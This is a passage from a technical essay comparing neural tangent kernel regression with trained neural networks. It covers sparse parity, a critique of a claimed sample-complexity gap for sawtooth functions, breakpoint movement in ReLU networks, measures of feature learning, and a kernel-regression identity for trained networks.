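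A trained network can break this symmetry. Gradient descent increases the weights on the four bits that matter, which reduces the problem from 30 inputs to four. A fixed kernel cannot single out those bits because it does not depend on the labels.

Ganguli and Constantinescu write that the kernel never leaves the baseline of 1, but their table gives 0.76 for three of 30 bits and 5,000 samples. This is the only case with more samples than products of the target's size. They also estimate that the kernel needs about $30^4$, or 810,000, samples for four of 30 bits. Under the conservation law, several tens of thousands could be enough, because there are only 27,405 products of that size.

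### The cost of a sawtooth

The same paper makes a theoretical claim about depth. The tent function rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of $[0,1]$ and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying it $L$ times gives a sawtooth with $2^{L-1}$ teeth, which a network with $L$ layers of two neurons each can compute exactly. Ganguli and Constantinescu mirror the sawtooth to cover the circle and claim that kernel regression needs on the order of $4^L$ samples to learn it, whereas the best possible method for networks of this size needs only a power of $L$.

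The mirrored sawtooth has $2^L$ teeth, so most of it is a wave of frequency $2^L$. (The paper puts the frequency at half this, which doesn't affect the argument.) Under the kernel's $1/k^2$ law, the sawtooth's squared norm is of order $4^L$. The paper then uses the worst-case result that, with noisy data, every method has an expected error of at least a constant times $R^2/n$ on some function with squared norm at most $R^2$. It sets $R$ to the norm of the sawtooth and concludes that the sawtooth itself has this error.

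That step is invalid because the result only guarantees that *some* function with that norm is hard to learn, and it need not be the sawtooth. For instance, a slow wave with an amplitude of about $2^L$ has the same norm. Also, no positive lower bound on error can hold across all methods for a single target, since a method that always outputs the sawtooth has no error when the sawtooth is the target.

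Even the worst function of that norm does not need $4^L$ samples. By the early-stopping calculation in the previous section, the missing part of the target is at most of order $\|f\|_K^2/t$ and the fitted noise is of order $\sigma^2\sqrt t/n$. Balancing them gives an error of order

$$\Big(\frac{\|f\|_K\,\sigma^2}{n}\Big)^{2/3}.$$

The number of samples needed to reach a fixed error therefore grows in proportion to the norm, which is of order $2^L$, and not to its square. The constant in the paper's lower bound must change as $L$ grows.

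Without noise, samples at the sawtooth's $2^{L+1}$ corners, which are equally spaced around the circle, determine it completely. Straight segments between these samples reproduce the sawtooth, and the ReLU NTK joins dense samples with nearly straight segments. If the noiseless samples are equally spaced but not aligned with the corners, eight per tooth reduce the average squared error to 0.8% of the variance. For $L=12$, that is 32,768 samples, compared with 16.8 million for $4^L$.

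The kernel cannot do much better than this. Two waves at every frequency below $2^L$ have larger eigenvalues than the sawtooth's main wave, so by the estimate for random samples, the main wave's learnability is at most about $n/2^{L+1}$. The kernel therefore needs on the order of $2^L$ samples, which is still exponential in the number of layers. The paper's main conclusion still holds, but the gap appears at a much larger $L$. Ignoring constants, as the paper's comparison does, $4^L$ overtakes $L^4$ after $L=4$, while $2^L$ overtakes it only after $L=16$.

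The networks did not learn the sawtooth either. Ganguli and Constantinescu tried wider and deeper networks, skip connections, smooth activations and several optimisers. For $L\ge5$, every configuration they tried ended at a test loss of about $1/12$, the variance of the sawtooth, so the networks had learned only its average. The sawtooth therefore shows that a small network with the right parameters exists, but it is no evidence that a trained network would predict better than the kernel.

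### Neurons that move to the samples

In one dimension, we can see how a kernel that changes during training affects the fitted curve. A ReLU neuron $c\,\max(0,ax-b)$ bends the curve at $x=b/a$. In the kernel regime these breakpoints hardly move, and the network fits the data by adjusting many small bends. In what Williams and colleagues call the adaptive regime, the breakpoints move and cluster at the samples.

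Which of these happens depends on the balance between the layers. Multiplying $a$ and $b$ by a positive number and dividing $c$ by it leaves the function unchanged. It follows that under gradient flow the quantity

$$\delta=c^2-a^2-b^2$$

stays constant for each neuron. If $\delta$ is very negative, the input weights are large, a given change in the function barely shifts the breakpoint, and the output weight does most of the work. If $\delta$ is very positive, the output weight is large and small changes in $a$ and $b$ are enough to fit the data, so the breakpoint moves easily. The prefactor matters too. With $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum, the breakpoints of a wide network stay almost still for any ordinary values of $\delta$.

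A sample attracts breakpoints when its current error is large and opposite in sign to a weighted average of the errors around it. Williams and colleagues fitted a sine wave with different values of $\delta$, and breakpoints clustered at the samples as $\delta$ increased.

The two regimes measure bending differently. When only the output weights are trained, the kernel norm is a weighted integral of $f''(x)^2$, which penalises one sharp corner more than many gentle bends. In the adaptive regime, with a small penalty on the size of the weights, the network minimises $\int|f''(x)|\,dx$, the total amount of turning. For the samples $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the natural cubic spline has a total turning of 3, while straight segments have 2 and every other curve through the samples has more than 2.

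A histogram of the breakpoints before and after training is a better test of whether a network is in the kernel regime than the curve is, because a network in that regime can also produce nearly straight segments. If the breakpoints have clustered at the samples during training, the fixed kernel is the wrong model, even if its prediction looks right.

Better predictions don't automatically follow. Williams and colleagues see no clear advantage for either regime with a single input.

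### Does a changing kernel mean better predictions?

Researchers often attribute the success of neural networks to feature learning, and often measure it by how far the kernel or the hidden layers move. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) argue that this movement is separate from the network's success. They define the benefit of feature learning as the kernel interpolant's test error minus the trained network's, and test whether measures of movement predict it.

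The networks' advantage over their kernels depended strongly on the target and the number of samples. Some targets were staircase functions, which are sums of products in which each product adds a new variable to the earlier ones, such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$. Others depended on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. On both kinds, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude lower than their kernels', but only beyond about 1,000 samples. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a convolutional network and its kernel had similar errors up to about 10,000 training images.

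To test the measures of movement, Göring and colleagues trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Nothing learned from shuffled labels can help on new data, so a measure of useful features should differ between the two cases. The change in the NTK did not distinguish them for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Another measure, the number of eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer that account for 95% of the output, failed on both the CIFAR-10 photographs and the staircase functions.

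On staircase functions, the change in the NTK at first looked informative, because it rose at around 3,000 samples for true labels but not for shuffled ones. Multiplying the network's output by 100, which makes training lazier, removed this difference. The paper reports that the test error hardly changed, and concludes that the measure doesn't track generalisation. But it also reports that the learning curves for true and shuffled labels became indistinguishable, which is hard to reconcile with a low error on the true labels, so the photographs are the more convincing case.

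Together with the result on products of four bits, this suggests that the kernel must change for a network to learn some targets, but that this change is never enough by itself. No fixed fully connected kernel could have matched the network's error on those products with 10,000 samples, so the kernel had to change. On shuffled labels, the kernel also changes, but the predictions are worthless. In the parity experiment, the two sine networks had the same kernel but scored 82% and 100%, so the kernel alone could not have determined the result there either.

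For someone with a handful of samples, the sample counts in these experiments matter more than the size of the gaps, because the large gaps appeared with thousands of samples and high-dimensional inputs. With 50 samples of a smooth curve, both methods were accurate. Few of these experiments used between five and 50 samples, so the protocol above is still worth running on one's own problem.

### Interpolation with the kernel after training

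A formula of the same form can survive even when the kernel moves a long way. Take a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with hidden biases but no output bias. Doubling all its parameters multiplies its output by four, and by Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions, $\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta),\theta\rangle=2f(x;\theta)$. Train it on half the average squared error plus a penalty $\tfrac\mu2\|\theta\|^2$ until the gradient is zero:

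$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)+\mu\,\theta=0 .$$

The inner product of this equation with $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$ is

$$2\mu\,f(x)=\frac1n\,K_\theta(x,X)\big(y-f(X)\big),$$

and solving it at the training inputs first gives

$$f(x)=K_\theta(x,X)\big(K_\theta(X,X)+2\mu n I\big)^{-1}y .$$

The trained network is exactly a kernel regression with ridge $2\mu n$, at any width and however far the parameters have travelled. The kernel is the one at the end of training. (The derivation needs the gradients to exist, so it fails if a breakpoint lies exactly on a sample, which is where the adaptive regime tends to put them.)

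Unlike the infinite-width formula, this one cannot make predictions before training, because $K_\theta$ depends on the training values. It is more useful for diagnosis, since plotting $K_\theta(x,x_i)$ next to the initial kernel shows which inputs have become more alike. In the problem where only four of 30 bits are relevant, for example, two strings that agree on those four should become more similar than two that agree on four others.

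Without the penalty, there is a version for a kernel that moves early and then settles. If it is nearly constant after time $T$, the equation for the initial function applies from that moment on, with $f_T$ in place of $f_0$:

$$f_\infty(x)=f_T(x)+K_T(x,X)K_T(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_T(X)\big).$$

Trying earlier and earlier values of $T$ shows when the kernel stopped changing in ways that affect the prediction. If $T=0$ reproduces the final curve, the network was in the kernel regime from the start.
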